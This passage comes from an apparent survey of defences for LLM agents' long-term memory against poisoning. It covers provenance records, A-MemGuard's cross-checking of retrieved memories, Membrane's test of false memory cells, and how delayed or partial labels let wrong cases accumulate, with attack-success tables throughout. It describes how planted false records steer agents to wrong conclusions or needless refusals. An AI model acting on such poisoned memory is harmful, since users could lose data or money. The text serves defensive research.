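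Another defence is provenance, a record of where each entry came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that attach the source, version and time to an entry when they write it. Snapshots and logs of each write then let an operator find the effects of a bad entry and restore an earlier version of the store. Recording the source at the time of writing matters because text can lose its connection to an untrusted source when an agent summarizes it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proves in a formal model that the system has to bind each entry to its origin when writing it, and that checking the entry's content or later history is not enough.

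### Comparing memories with each other

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reason in *A-MemGuard* that a false record may look harmless alone but lead to an unusual conclusion in a particular case, so their system checks for false records when the agent uses its memories. For each request, the agent retrieves four memories and reasons from each one separately. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of facts and relations, measures how far it departs from the others, and drops any memory whose chain differs too much. It stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, and the agent revises any later plan that resembles a stored lesson.

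The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their final goal. Ranges cover two methods of searching memory:

| Test and model | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.8–36.2% |
| Hospital records, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 6.4–36.2% |
| General questions, GPT-4o-mini | 28.2–36.0% | 18.0–23.3% |
| General questions, Llama 3 8B | 48.1–53.8% | 34.4–42.9% |
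| False records planted through ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 25.6% |
| False records planted through ordinary requests, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 23.3% |

Wei and colleagues report in their abstract that A-MemGuard reduces attack success by more than 95%. On hospital records, the success rate fell that much at the retrieval stage, from 100% to about 2% or less, but the final success rate fell by 64% to 94%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 47 cases. The effect on harmless tasks also varied. With GPT-4o-mini and one search method, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 71.3% on hospital records but rose from 63.0% to 76.7% on general questions.

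Attacks succeeded less often when the agent compared more memories. With Llama on hospital records, the success rate fell from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight.

The method assumes that most stored records are correct, so, like a majority vote, it can fail if they share a mistake. It may also discard the only useful record of a new threat. Suppose an agent has recorded one scam that imitates a gift-card balance page, along with many harmless balance pages. When the scam returns, the agent retrieves the one correct warning and three harmless cases. Because the warning leads to a different conclusion from the others, the system could treat it as the false record. Disagreement is a better reason to investigate the page further than to ignore the minority.

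### Membrane's poisoning test

The researchers behind *Membrane* added false cells to its memory in two ways. Some false cells went through the normal learning process, and others went straight into the store. They made up 10% or 20% of the memory, and either labelled safe requests as unsafe or unsafe requests as safe. These are the results at 20%:

| False cells | False refusal rate, when safe requests are labelled unsafe | Attack success rate, when unsafe requests are labelled safe |
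|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Added through normal learning | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Written directly into the store | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Written directly, with less weight for unchecked cells | 10.8% | 2.1% |

False cells were much more effective at causing refusals than at letting attacks through. The researchers attribute this to the guard treating retrieved cells as background information rather than as verdicts. The critic, which checks whether a retrieved cell fits the request, removed only 33% to 44% of the false cells that the search returned. The guard's attack success rate also started at 2.1%, far below its rate on the harder jailbreaks in the main tests, so these requests may have been easy to recognize. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knew the guard's prompt.

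Giving unchecked cells less weight removed the problem completely, but it can also keep useful cells from reaching the guard. The system ranks cells by similarity multiplied by weight, and unchecked cells had a weight of 0.1. Membrane's similarity scale runs from 0 to 1, and two texts with a cosine similarity of zero score 0.5 on it. An unchecked cell that matched the request perfectly would therefore score 0.1 and rank below a checked cell on an unrelated subject. In a store with plenty of checked cells, the guard would never receive the unchecked one, so a legitimate lesson about a new attack would have no effect until someone approved it.

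### Who supplies the correct label, and when

Nearly all of these protections depend on someone finding out what the right verdict was. Each source of labels has its own blind spot:

| Source of the label | Example | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | MemoPhishAgent's stored cases | Any mistake that the agent makes repeatedly |
| An outside service | Pages that MemoPhishAgent flags | Phishing pages that the agent cleared |
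| A language model as judge | Self-Evolving Defense | Harm that the judge does not recognize |
| Users | LiSA | Attacks that nobody notices |
| Human experts | AgentAuditor | Cases they have no time to review |

Labels that cover only some outcomes also bias the store. MemoPhishAgent's missed attacks, which never reach the outside service, would stay in memory as harmless cases. On SocPhish, they would make up only about 44 of some 2,255 harmless verdicts (2%), but they probably resemble other phishing pages, so the agent is most likely to retrieve them when it is judging another attack.

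Users' reports have a similar gap, because people notice when a guardrail refuses a reasonable request but are less likely to notice that an agent leaked their data. They may find out only after money has disappeared. Reports will therefore tend to make a guardrail more lenient unless someone also looks for missed attacks.

Delay matters because attacks continue while the agent waits for the correct label. The average phishing cluster in the study by Nahapetyan and colleagues had 48 pages and lasted 40 days. If pages appear at a steady rate and the correct label takes ten days to arrive, the detector will have processed about 12 pages by then. An agent that misjudged the first page and copied its own verdict to the rest could have stored 12 wrong cases, more than enough for a unanimous vote.

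LiSA's simulation delayed feedback by at most one day. In the intrusion tests and Membrane's stream of new attacks, feedback arrived after every case. Longer delays could change the results considerably, especially for short campaigns that end before anyone has confirmed the first attack.

An agent could mark new cases as provisional until a label arrives. It could use a provisional case to decide where to look but would not count it in a vote. Once someone corrected a verdict, the system would need to re-examine later cases that had relied on it. To make this possible, each episode must list the earlier cases the agent consulted. Chen and colleagues do not mention such a list among the contents of MemoPhishAgent's episodes.
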